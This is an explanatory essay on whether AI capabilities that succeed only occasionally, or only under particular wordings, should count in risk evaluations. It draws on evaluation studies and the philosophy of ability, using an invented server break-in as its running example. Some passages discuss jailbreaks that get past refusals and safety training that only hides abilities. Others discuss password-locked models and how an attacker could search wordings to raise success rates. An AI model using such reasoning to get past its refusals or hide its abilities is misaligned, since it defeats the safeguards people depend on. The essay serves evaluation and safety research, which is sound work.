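# When an AI capability that works only sometimes, or only with the right wording, matters for risk

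## Success rates, wordings and the question at issue

AI language models often give different answers to the same request, and can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, therefore often find that a model completes a harmful task in only a few attempts out of a hundred, or only when someone phrases the request in a particular way. Evaluators, developers and philosophers disagree about whether such a capability should count as present when they judge how much risk a model poses.

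In an invented case, an evaluator asks a model to break into a test server that runs out-of-date software. Each attempt (one complete run of the model on the task, from the prompt to the final output or the cutoff) costs one dollar. After 100 attempts, the evaluator has spent 100 dollars and the model has broken in once. One reader could correctly conclude that the model nearly always fails, and another that the expected cost per success is about 100 dollars, which is little money to a criminal who wants the data on a real server of the same kind.

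Measured success rates are also less certain than they look. Because a model's results depend partly on chance, one success in 100 attempts is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 18. Results also depend partly on how the evaluator sets up the task, so the underlying rate holds only for the conditions of the test.

### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

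A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software adds one to the text by drawing at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If the model gives 70% to a token that leads towards a careful look at the server and 30% to one that leads towards a hasty guess, about three attempts in ten will start towards the guess. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, their report on a joint test by government AI institutes, that higher temperatures make a model's choices more diverse and less consistent.

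In practice, outputs vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to the combination of rounding and changing batch sizes. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the sum. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, whose size changes with traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a change in the last digits can change which one is more probable.

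A single different token can change whether a model succeeds at a task, because its later choices depend on everything it has already written. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three coding models on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times in each of twelve set-ups, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In two of these attempts, both at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B was asked to add a small feature to Django, a widely used web framework. The attempts were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with a phrase about searching for a particular piece of code and the other with a phrase about checking the source in general. In the first, the model went straight to a file whose location it had assumed, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

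Mixed results of this kind are common. Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking exercises. One model both succeeded and failed on 45 exercises (57%), and the other did so on 39 (49%). In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, 12 models made three attempts at each of 73 tasks, and 31% of model-task pairs had mixed results. That share is probably an undercount, because three attempts will miss some mixed results that ten would reveal.

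More capable models can still succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Outcome consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, and so more ways for two attempts to differ. Two benchmarks are limited evidence for a general claim about progress.

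### Why the wording changes the result

All of that variation occurs with a fixed prompt, and changing the prompt adds another kind. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models from 2024 each of 198 PhD-level science questions 100 times under several wordings, one beginning with "Please" and another with "I order you". GPT-4o's accuracy under these two wordings differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Across all the questions, the differences were negligible.

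Seah and colleagues likewise found that changing the instructions had little effect on average. On the hacking exercises, adding instructions to reason step by step lowered one model's success rate from about 68% to about 62%, and the overall effect of the prompt was not statistically significant. Evaluators can therefore nearly ignore wording when they want an average over many tasks, but not when they are concerned with one particular break-in, because that task may be one of those where a few words change the success rate by 60 points.

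Repeating the test does not expose the problem either. *When Stability Fails* (2026) includes a comparison of two similar prompts that both ask for a ranked list of 20 genes from identical data. For some models each prompt gave nearly the same list every time, and yet the two lists hardly overlapped. A hundred attempts under one wording can therefore measure that wording precisely and reveal nothing about the next one. The most extreme figure comes from *AfriSyCo* (2026), a test of whether a model gives way to a confidently phrased claim. On 48 items in Twi, a language of Ghana, a small model called Qwen3-8B chose the answer under test 70.8% of the time with one phrasing and 4.2% with a paraphrase. (That is a tendency and not a skill, so it shows how far wording can move a measurement rather than how far it can move an ability.)

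Some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the grading. A grading program that requires a fixed format will mark a correct answer wrong if a new wording leads the model to lay it out differently. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) replaced such programs with a language model as judge, and the ranking of four open models became much more stable across prompts, with the rank correlation rising from 0.31 to 0.92. But the judge is also sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent versions of the judge's instructions produced opposite majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. It is still unclear how much of the sensitivity would remain with perfect grading.

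A verifier does the grading. It can be any person, program or experiment that tells a correct output from an incorrect one. In the invented case, it could be a short program that checks whether the model has retrieved a file kept on the server.

### What a success rate belongs to

A success rate is the share of attempts that complete the task under a stated prompt, set of tools and budget. Without those conditions, the number has no clear meaning. Bjarnason and colleagues measured one coding model, DeepSWE-preview, at 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, on the same tasks with the same tools. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about 64% at both temperatures they tried. A model's most probable path through a task can be worse than a more random one, and nobody could have known in advance which model this would be true for.

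When Seah and colleagues took away two models' tool for running Python programs, the models usually found a way round, for example by starting Python from the command line, and their success fell only a little. But on the hacking exercises one model used about 13 times as many tokens and the other about 120 times as many, which matters for cost because developers commonly charge by the token. Raising the token limit helped a lot when the limit was low and hardly at all when it was high. One model's success rate on these exercises passed 50% within 125,000 tokens an attempt, while raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved either model's success rate. An evaluator who had stopped at 10,000 tokens would have reported a much weaker model.

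Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. For example, an evaluator might notice that most of the 99 failed break-ins ended in the same avoidable typing error, and rewrite the instructions until it stops. If the success rate then rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, the price of a successful break-in falls from about 100 dollars to about 5, even though the model hasn't changed.

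### Three questions inside "can it do this?"

People who ask whether a model can break into the server may want to know what happens on a typical attempt. The success rate under ordinary conditions measures this, and the invented model typically fails.

They may instead want to know what the model can do with good elicitation and credit for its best attempt. The two answers can differ widely. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, with a different set of tools, solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. Evaluators call the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts pass@k. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work on real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. If only the best runs had been reported, it would have tied with Claude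 Opus, which also peaked at 0.80.

Meincke and colleagues make the same point with science questions on which a random guess is right a quarter of the time. They scored the same attempts under different standards. When GPT-4o had to answer a question correctly in all 100 attempts for it to count, it did about 5 percentage points better than guessing, a difference small enough to be chance. When a majority was enough, it did about 22 points better. They also describe a standard that counts any question the model answers correctly at least once in 100 attempts.

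Confusing typical with best performance has misled researchers in safety testing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the first drew 392 responses to each harmful request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising, while the second drew only one. The first figure is close to a best-of-many rate and the second is a single-try rate, so the gap between them does not show which technique is better.

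The remaining question is what a given person can achieve with the model. Answering it requires a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. One example is a lone thief with 500 dollars and no hacking skill who uses the model to copy customer records from a small firm. The answer also requires a measure of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. If the thief would never have got in alone and now gets in for 100 dollars, the uplift is large. For a professional who could have done the same job in ten minutes without the model, it is close to zero.

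In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno pictures this as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the skill, money, equipment and access the actor already has, and a model may supply some of the missing rungs. The rungs need separate measurement because, in biology for example, a model can improve what people write down without enabling them to complete the laboratory work. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. He also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on completing a multi-step procedure.

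The three questions can have different answers for the same model. The model in the invented example fails on a typical attempt, succeeds at its best, and may or may not help the thief. Whether it helps depends on facts that can't be learned from the 100 attempts, such as whether the thief can set the model up and whether the firm notices failed break-ins.

### Four answers in dispute

Much depends on which reading people adopt, including whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's own safety rules require stronger safeguards. People who work on the problem give four broad answers.

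Some hold that any success counts, so the one break-in proves that the model can produce a break-in, despite the 99 failures. Much red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, relies on this view, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming as often serving as a type of "existence proof". Others count only reliable success. We wouldn't normally say that a novice who hits the bullseye once in a hundred throws is able to hit it, and philosophers have written a good deal about what separates an ability from a fluke.

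Others consider the price. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the break-in costs about 100 dollars at a dollar an attempt and about a million at 10,000 dollars an attempt. On this view, the success rate has no significance until it is combined with the price per attempt. Some say the answer depends on the task and the actor. One success in a hundred is plenty for a thief who can keep trying servers until one opens, but close to useless for someone whose first failure sets off an alarm.

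## Whether an occasional success shows an ability

The view that any success counts rests on a short argument: the model did it, therefore it can do it. For the invented model that broke into a test server once in 100 attempts, the full argument goes like this:

1. On one attempt, the model broke into the server.
2. Anything that does something is able to do it.
3. So the model was able to break into the server on that attempt.
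4. The model is the same now as it was then.
5. So the model can break into servers like this one.

The assumption that the model stays the same between attempts is safer than the same assumption about a person. A sprinter ages, but a model is a fixed set of numbers that an attempt doesn't change. The argument is weaker where it assumes that doing something shows the ability to do it, and where it generalizes from one attempt to servers in general.

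Nearly everyone would agree that one break-in does not show that a model can break into servers in general. Philosophers distinguish a specific ability, such as being able to hit the bullseye on a throw at 3 pm, from a general one, such as being able to hit bullseyes. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the inference from success to ability, but even he expects everyone to agree that it is false for general abilities. One break-in can therefore show at most that the model was able to break in on that attempt. An evaluator who reports that a model "can break into unpatched servers" needs a further premise about how often, or under what conditions, it succeeds. The inference to specific abilities still matters, because a thief wants to get into a particular server on a particular night.

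### The lucky bullseye

The philosopher Anthony Kenny raised the problem in 1976 with examples of chance success, and darts players have been common in the literature since. Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* gives a version of one of Kenny's cases, in which a player who struggles to hit the board at all hits the bullseye by luck.

Once the player has hit the bullseye, he has a good argument that he was able to hit it on that throw, because he did. It also sounds incoherent to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will". If people never do what they can't do, then doing something shows that they were able to do it.

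Before the throw, a chance of success doesn't seem to be enough for ability. A player who says he can hit the bullseye with his next dart is claiming that the bullseye is within his control, and a small chance of a fluke doesn't make that true. Boylan builds a counterexample from this, again following Kenny. A player never misses the board, but he regularly hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and the top when he aims for the bottom. He knows that his next dart will hit one half or the other. If success proved ability, then either he can hit the top on this throw or he can hit the bottom on this throw, and neither seems true. If the board had a million tiny regions, there would have to be a particular region that this bad player can hit on this throw, which is very hard to believe.

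Boylan's solution depends on the difference between an open future and a settled past. On his account, someone can do a thing if one of their available options settles that they will do it. An expert with a throw that never misses has such an option, so it is true that she can hit the bullseye. It is false that a player can hit it if every throw he could make will miss the board. For a player in between, whose throws leave the result open, it is neither true nor false that he can hit the bullseye. If his dart does hit it, that success is then settled, and it becomes true that he was able to hit it.

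Suppose the invented model's one break-in came on attempt 63. On Boylan's account, that success proves only that the model was able to break in on attempt 63. Just before attempt 64, the claim that it can break in on attempt 64 is neither true nor false, although nothing about the model has changed.

### Trying, and knowing what to do

Boylan's account develops an older theory, which philosophers trace to David Hume, that a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, call this the conditional analysis and think it is nearly right. It explains why we hesitate to agree when Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, says she can hit the bullseye. It isn't clear that she would hit it if she tried.

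But the analysis is wrong in other cases. A skilled golfer is able to make an easy shot even if a freak gust of wind blows the ball off course when he tries. A healthy man can breathe normally for five minutes, but not by trying to, because concentrating on his breathing would disturb it. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore change the condition, so that a person can do something if they would do it by trying some action that is practically available to them. The golfer had such an action, because he would have made the shot if he had tried to aim a little further to the right.

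Whether someone has an ability then depends largely on which actions count as available. In an example from Mandelkern and colleagues, Lizzie faces 100 buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize, and she may press only once. She can press any button, including the winning one, yet it isn't clearly true that she can win the prize. They explain this by requiring that the person know the action is a way to reach the goal. A bystander who knows that the seventh button wins can still truthfully say that Lizzie can win, since she only has to press it. Mandelkern and colleagues accept both readings, one relative to what Lizzie knows and the other relative to all the facts.

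The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly argues in *Ability and Possibility* (2020) that "able" is ambiguous, so accidental success is enough on one reading but not on the other. He calls the weaker reading effective ability, which requires only that you can do something that would amount to success. Transparent ability also requires that you know what that is. A man who doesn't know the digits of pi can effectively recite the first ten, because he can say "three", "one", "four" and so on, but he can't transparently recite them. In a later blog post, *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz accepts that he can effectively beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, since he only needs to move the pieces in a certain way.

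Effective ability therefore requires little, and Schwarz tests how little with the example of a machine that throws darts. When Bob presses a button, the machine launches a dart in a direction that looks random but depends on a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose outputs follow from its internal state. If the current state would send the next dart into the bullseye, Schwarz thinks that Bob can hit the bullseye by pressing the button, even though he would miss in almost any slightly different situation. Schwarz is unsure whether Bob can hit it if the machine is truly random and he never presses the button. He is also unsure whether a program that outputs random symbols can translate *War and Peace*. He considers ruling out remarkable coincidences, but then the machine could hit any unremarkable spot on the wall but not the bullseye, which he finds no better.

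Language models usually resemble the pseudo-random machine, because the software that samples their tokens uses a similar generator. Whether the next break-in succeeds may therefore already depend on a number in a computer's memory. It could then be true that the model can effectively break in on this attempt, but that doesn't help a thief or an evaluator who doesn't know the number.

Mandelkern has since changed his mind about control and now thinks that even a fluke shows a specific ability. His evidence is how people judge probabilities. Suppose Susie hits the bullseye once in every thousand throws. The natural estimate of the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm, he says, is 0.1%. If she might not throw at all, the chance that she will hit it falls, but the chance that she is able to hit it stays at 0.1%. If ability required control, the chance that she is able to hit it would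 be zero, because we know that she has no control. On this view, we can't assert the claims in Kenny's examples because we don't know whether they are true, and we mistake them for false claims.

The evidence is thin, consisting mostly of Mandelkern's own judgements, which he says match informal polling. But his way of speaking suits risk assessment well because it keeps the figure the evaluator measured, which a verdict of "can" or "can't" would leave out. In his terms, there is a 1% chance that the invented model is able to break in on its next attempt.

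### An account made for models

Most of these examples concern people, who have aims and can know things. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning models, mainly language models. They want their account of general capabilities to have three features, and they illustrate each with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

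Harding and Sharadin require reliability because Kevin might judge a single vase correctly by luck. To make the same point about models, they imagine one called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with all tokens equally likely. UNIFORM might write any text that a language model could, including the commands for a break-in. If a possible success were enough to show an ability, UNIFORM would have every ability that can be shown in text. They conclude that very few ability claims are true of it. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the chance that UNIFORM writes one particular 20-token command is about 1 in 10^94.

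They also separate competence from performance. Kevin keeps his eye for vases when he is distracted or the light is bad, and a model's ability likewise shouldn't depend on whether an evaluator chose a suitable set-up. They therefore identify a model with its core function, which scores the possible next tokens. They treat everything else, such as the prompt, the temperature and the tools, as background conditions, like the lighting in Kevin's room.

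Harding and Sharadin's last requirement is that success should not be a coincidence. If Kevin has memorised which vases are fakes, he will score perfectly on those vases but still be unable to recognise a forgery he hasn't seen. If someone tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the answer will be right even though the model has not done the addition. They also give a real case, in which BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely through shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples that researchers wrote to defeat the shortcuts.

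The definition combines these requirements. An evaluator first decides what counts as doing X. A model is then able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across many instances of the task when its output is best explained as directed at X. The phrase "directed at X" replaces "trying" in the older theory, so nobody has to decide whether models have intentions.

Harding and Sharadin propose testing a model by changing its input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question is reworded to ask for "the sum of" the two numbers. An evaluator runs many instances of the task under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that are not directed at the task, and checks whether the model succeeds reliably on the rest under at least one of those sets.

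Excluding some outputs can change the success rate considerably. Suppose the invented model refused to help in 90 of the 100 attempts on the server. It then tried to break in only ten times and succeeded once, so its success rate when it tried was one in ten, not one in 100. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly works by making it try the harmful task less often, while leaving it about as good at the task when it does try. A low success rate that comes from refusals is therefore poor evidence of inability, because someone who gets past the refusals will see the higher rate.

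The test is harder to apply to a model that succeeds only sometimes. It requires the output to stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, but a sampled model can produce different outputs from the same input. An evaluator would have to compare many outputs before and after each change, and a single break-in doesn't provide enough of them.

The definition also has trouble with a model that never aims at X, because such a model never fails while aiming at X and so may seem to satisfy the condition trivially. Harding and Sharadin raise this problem for a model whose training has made it refuse hate speech perfectly, and which intuitively has lost the ability to produce it. They say they could borrow the idea of practically available actions from Mandelkern and colleagues, and suggest measuring an action's availability to a language model by how likely the model is to produce it. UNIFORM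 seems to need the same treatment, since its output is never directed at anything.

Harding and Sharadin do not put a number on "reliably". They say in a footnote that the reliability required depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities, such as hate speech, a single situation that brings one out may be enough to worry us. If the required reliability can fall almost to zero when the harm is serious enough, the reliability requirement no longer separates the 1% break-in from a real capability, and only the non-coincidence requirement still excludes UNIFORM. An evaluator would then have to ask whether the one successful attack was a response to the weakness in that server, and the other 99 attempts would matter much less.

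The reason for the concession applies better to some harms than to others, though. A single piece of hate speech is harmful wherever it appears, but one working attack among 99 failures does harm only if someone uses it, and a thief may have to pay for the failed attempts or risk getting caught.

### Drawing the line at a number

Other researchers do set a number. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study whether reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers a program can check gives it new capabilities or only brings out ones it already had. They define capability by the model's success rate on each individual problem. Below about 2.3%, the model counts as incapable of solving the problem. At 12.5% or above, a threshold meant to exclude "lucky guesses", it counts as capable. Anything in between is a transitional state.

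The definition helps explain how an ability can seem to appear suddenly. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time and counts as incapable. If training raises each step to 70%, the model solves the problem about 17% of the time and counts as capable, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already sometimes get right.

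Both cutoffs come from a number of samples. If a model fails 128 times out of 128, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 3/128, or 2.3%. The upper cutoff is 1/8, because someone who runs eight samples can then expect one success on average. (They may well get none. At exactly 12.5%, all eight samples fail about a third of the time.)

Any such cutoff can be criticised as arbitrary. A model at 12.4% hardly differs from one at 12.5%, and it is hard to see what fact about the model would put the line there. The cutoff can be defended as reflecting a budget, but then it has to move when the budget does. Someone who can afford 64 samples should count a problem as solvable from 1/64, or about 1.6%, which is below the rate at which Wang and colleagues declare it practically impossible. Their cutoff would also class the invented break-in as practically impossible,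 although it succeeds 1% of the time at an expected cost of 100 dollars.

A cutoff on the success rate also fails to identify lucky guesses. Someone who answers four-option questions at random is right 25% of the time, which is well above the 12.5% cutoff. Nobody breaks into a server by typing at random, so one successful break-in in 100 attempts is much better evidence of skill than 25 correct answers in 100 on the quiz. This matters little for the experiments by Wang and colleagues, which use algebra problems whose answers are hard to guess, but it makes their numbers unreliable for other tasks. A better standard would compare the success rate with what chance alone would produce, which is closer to what Harding and Sharadin mean by non-coincidence.

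Mandelkern objects to thresholds more generally. There seems to be a small chance that Susie is able to hit the bullseye, but if ability required a good chance of success, we could be certain that she isn't. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because we can always imagine a worse player for whom the same problem arises.

An arbitrary line can still be useful. Speed limits are arbitrary in this sense, even though driving fast differs from driving slowly. But people choose speed limits with accidents in mind, whereas the cutoffs at 2.3% and 12.5% reflect how many samples it was convenient to draw.

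### A four-digit lock

A lock with four digits has 10,000 possible codes, so a single guess has a 0.01% chance of opening it. Someone allowed to try every code is certain to open it within 8 hours and 20 minutes, at three seconds a code. The philosophers' accounts apply easily to this lock, though they did not discuss it. Schwarz discusses the closest case in *Santorio on being neither able nor unable*, another blog post, where Maisy doesn't know the combination to a safe and has little time to try different ones. He says she is able to open it in one sense, because she could dial the right digits, and unable in another.

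| Account | Can she open it with one guess? | Can she open it with time for every code? |
|---|---|---|
| Boylan | Neither true nor false | Yes |
| Mandelkern and colleagues | Not clearly, given what she knows; yes, given all the facts | Yes |
| Mandelkern | There is a 0.01% chance that she can | Yes |
| Schwarz, effective ability | Yes | Yes |
| Schwarz, transparent ability | No | Yes |

The accounts disagree about whether she can open the lock with a single guess, but they agree that she can open it if she has all night. She can start at 0000 and count upwards, and she knows that this will work. The chance that any one guess succeeds hasn't changed, but the task is now to open the lock by morning rather than with this guess.

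The same ambiguity affects claims about models. Suppose a device enters one random code into a lock each time someone presses a button. It seems wrong to say that the device can open the lock, because it fails 9,999 times in 10,000. Now someone adds a motor that presses the button until the lock opens. On Harding and Sharadin's account, we have to decide whether the motor is a background condition, in which case the original device could open the lock all along, or part of a new device. They consider the same choice for language models largely conventional. They count sampling procedures and other software around the core function as background, but suggest that especially complex software, such as software that chains together many calls to the model, makes a new model. A short program that runs a model 100 times and keeps the attempt that worked could count as background or as part of a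 new model.

Repeated guessing works better on the lock than on most tasks. A person who works through the codes never repeats one, so she is certain to open the lock eventually. A model's separate attempts can repeat the same mistake, so retrying gives it only a probability of success, which depends on the number of attempts. The lock also opens when the code is right, so nobody has to judge whether a guess succeeded. And it allows unlimited guesses. If it jammed after three wrong codes, her chance of opening it would be 0.03%, and few people would say that she can open it, although each guess would be as good as before.

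### What the user can do

Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can do X from the claim that a user can do X with the model. They point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model even if the model itself cannot create malware. They leave the analysis of claims about what users can do for separate work.

Much of the dispute about misuse disappears if we ask what the user can do with the model. Suppose a thief has 500 dollars and can practise on a copy of the server, at a dollar an attempt, with the invented model that succeeds 1% of the time. He doesn't need it to be able to break in on any given attempt, because he can run it until something works, which gives him about a 99% chance of success within his budget. A philosopher who thinks that ability requires control and one who thinks that a fluke is enough can both say that he is very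 probably able to break in. They will still disagree about the model's abilities, but the firm that owns the server doesn't need to wait for them to agree before it responds to the risk.

The puzzle returns for users with less money. With 50 dollars, the thief has about a 40% chance of breaking in, and we can again ask whether he is able to do it or would only be lucky. The question seems less important here, because someone deciding how well to protect the server can use the 40% directly and gains nothing by first turning it into a yes or a no.

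The user claim can also be true when there is no uplift. Suppose Maisy opens the lock overnight using a machine that prints random four-digit codes. The claim is true, but she could have opened the lock faster by trying the codes in order. UNIFORM would not help a thief, because no thief has time for 10^94 attempts.

Claims about the model alone are still useful. A developer has to test a model before knowing who will use it, and can't run a separate test for every possible thief. Some risks also involve no user, for example when a model acts on its own over a long period and nobody is there to restart it after a failure. If the model can restart itself and notice when it has succeeded, though, it can keep trying until it succeeds, as a thief could. In those cases the evaluator needs something like Harding and Sharadin's account, with the background conditions stated.

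Finally, the user has to know what to do, and Schwarz's distinction is most useful here. A thief may have heard that some wording of the request gets the model to break in reliably, without knowing which. He can type any sentence, including the right one, so he has the effective ability. But if he has only one try, he is in the same position as Maisy in front of the safe. What he can do in practice depends on how many wordings he has time to test and whether somebody has already published the one that works.

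## Abilities that appear only under some wordings

How long a thief takes to find a wording that works depends on how the model's successes are spread across the possible wordings, which an average success rate doesn't measure.

Suppose an evaluator writes 20 versions of the request to break into the test server and tries each one many times on two new models. Model A succeeds 3% of the time under every version. Model B also averages 3%, but it succeeds 60% of the time under one version and never under the other 19.

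### Two definitions

Some researchers take the existential view, which counts a capability as present if at least one wording brings it out reliably. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of this view. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and it possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. For translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt isn't.

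On the robust view, a capability has to survive small changes of wording. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who study how to transfer abilities such as step-by-step reasoning from one model to another, count a capability as present if the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and is "robust to minor semantic perturbations" in those questions and prompts.

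These definitions classify the two models in opposite ways. On the existential view, model B has the capability, provided that 60% is reliable enough, and model A lacks it because no wording gets it above 3%. On the robust view, model A has the capability if the baseline is chance, because its 3% is far above chance and doesn't depend on the wording. Model B lacks it, despite having the same average, because it fails when the request is rephrased.

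The main argument for the existential view is that someone misusing a model needs only one wording that works and can keep using it. Greenblatt's definition covers what people could exploit through ordinary access to a model. It leaves out abilities that a little further training would bring out, which matter when people have a copy of the model and can train it themselves. The drawback of the existential view is that it is hard to show a model lacks an ability, because, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, a prompt that nobody has found yet might always do better.

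The robust view is easier to apply, because an evaluator can sample a set of wordings and then stop. It also protects against mistaking luck for a better wording. If an evaluator tries 1,000 wordings on model A, with ten attempts each, about three of them will succeed at least three times in ten by chance, and will look ten times better than they are. Anyone who picks the best wording therefore has to test it again with fresh attempts.

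Part of the dispute is about terminology. Balasubramanian and colleagues separate latent capabilities, which prompting or adjustments to the model's internal signals can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. They could call model B's capability latent, but that should not reassure the firm that owns the server.

### Spending thirty attempts

The two models can be equally useful or very different for someone with 30 attempts. If the thief picks one of the 20 wordings at random and repeats it, model A has a 0.97^30, or about 40%, chance of failing every time, so he has about a 60% chance of getting in. With model B, he has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the wording that works. If he picks it, at least one of 30 attempts will almost certainly succeed, but with any other wording no number of attempts will, so his overall chance is about 5%.

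If he instead picks a new wording at random for each attempt, each attempt on model B has a 1 in 20 chance of using the right wording and, if it does, a 60% chance of succeeding. His overall chance of success is 3% per attempt, the same as for model A, and about 60% over 30 attempts.

| How the attempts are spent | Chance of a success, model A | Chance of a success, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 attempts, one randomly chosen wording | 60% | 5% |
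| 30 attempts, a fresh random wording each time | 60% | 60% |
| 20 attempts, every wording once | 46% | 60% |
| 2 attempts, by someone who knows the best wording | 6% | 84% |

Model B also becomes much cheaper to use after the first success, because the thief then knows which wording worked. At a dollar an attempt, ten break-ins with model A cost about 333 dollars. With model B, the first costs about 33 dollars if he draws wordings at random, and the other nine cost about 1.67 dollars each, or about 48 dollars in total for all ten.

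Reporting only the 3% average hides all of this. Making 200 attempts under a single randomly chosen wording may be worse, because model B will fail every attempt in 19 cases out of 20. Evaluators should therefore report how much results vary both within and between wordings. Model A's success rate has a standard deviation of zero across the 20 wordings, so all the variation in its outcomes comes from chance within a wording. Model B's success rate has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and differences between wordings account for about 59% of the variance in its outcomes.

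Researchers who test whether AI products are dependable already separate the two. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) has one measure for whether a model gets the same result from identical inputs and another for whether it copes with reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compare accuracy on paraphrased instructions with accuracy on the original ones, on the principle that users should not need to discover "magic words". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, gives the formula as

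R = min(accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on the original wording, 1).

That suits a customer choosing a dependable tool but not a risk assessor. The formula caps the ratio at 1, so it discards every case in which a paraphrase does better than the original, and someone trying to misuse the model is looking for those cases. It also divides by zero if the evaluator's original wording is one of the 19 that fail with model B. A risk assessor would learn more from the average together with the success rate under the best wording, confirmed on fresh attempts.

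### What a special wording can do

A change in wording may raise a model's success rate because the model stops refusing. A model that declines to break into a server may go ahead when the request describes an authorised security test. The new request doesn't explain how to break in, so the model still has to supply the method. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work indicating that many techniques for making models harmless, or for removing dangerous knowledge, only hide abilities that jailbreaks can still bring out.

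A wording may instead select a way of working that the model already has. For example, an instruction to check the result of each command before typing the next one applies to any server. Sometimes the selection is accidental. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated than to other users, so those models were able to give the better answers. Similarly, small models tested in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) failed several multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in their own words.

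A wording may instead supply knowledge that the model lacked, as the French–English dictionary does. In the server example, such a prompt would name the flaw in the out-of-date software and give the command that exploits it.

A prompt counts against saying that the model has the capability only if it supplies knowledge needed for the task. If a prompt contains none of the steps of an attack, and the model succeeds too often for it to be luck, the steps came from the model. A password or a polite phrase in the prompt wouldn't help a model that doesn't know how to attack a server. If the prompt contains all of the steps, a model that could never have worked them out would succeed too, so the success is no evidence that this model could. It's no evidence that the model couldn't, either, because it might have managed without help.

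When a prompt supplies part of the solution, the model's success doesn't show that it could have worked out that part itself. If the prompt names a security flaw, for example, the model hasn't shown that it can find flaws, but it may have shown that it can exploit one it has been told about. An attacker may need only that narrower ability when the flaw is public knowledge.

### Finding out what the prompt contributed

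Many prompts lie between these cases. "Start with the login page" is partly advice about how to work and partly a clue. An evaluator can sort them out by varying the information in the prompt one step at a time:

- the bare request;
- the request plus irrelevant text of similar length;
- the request plus working instructions that would suit any server;
- the request plus a hint about where to look;
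- the request plus the flaw itself.

If success jumps when the prompt includes instructions on how to work, those instructions probably selected a way of working, but if it jumps only when the prompt describes the flaw, the prompt supplied information the model lacked.

Two further changes make the result more reliable. The evaluator can replace the real flaw described in the prompt with a false one. If the model still succeeds, it wasn't relying on that information. The evaluator can also test the model on a second server with a different flaw, where general instructions should still help but the answer supplied for the first server shouldn't.

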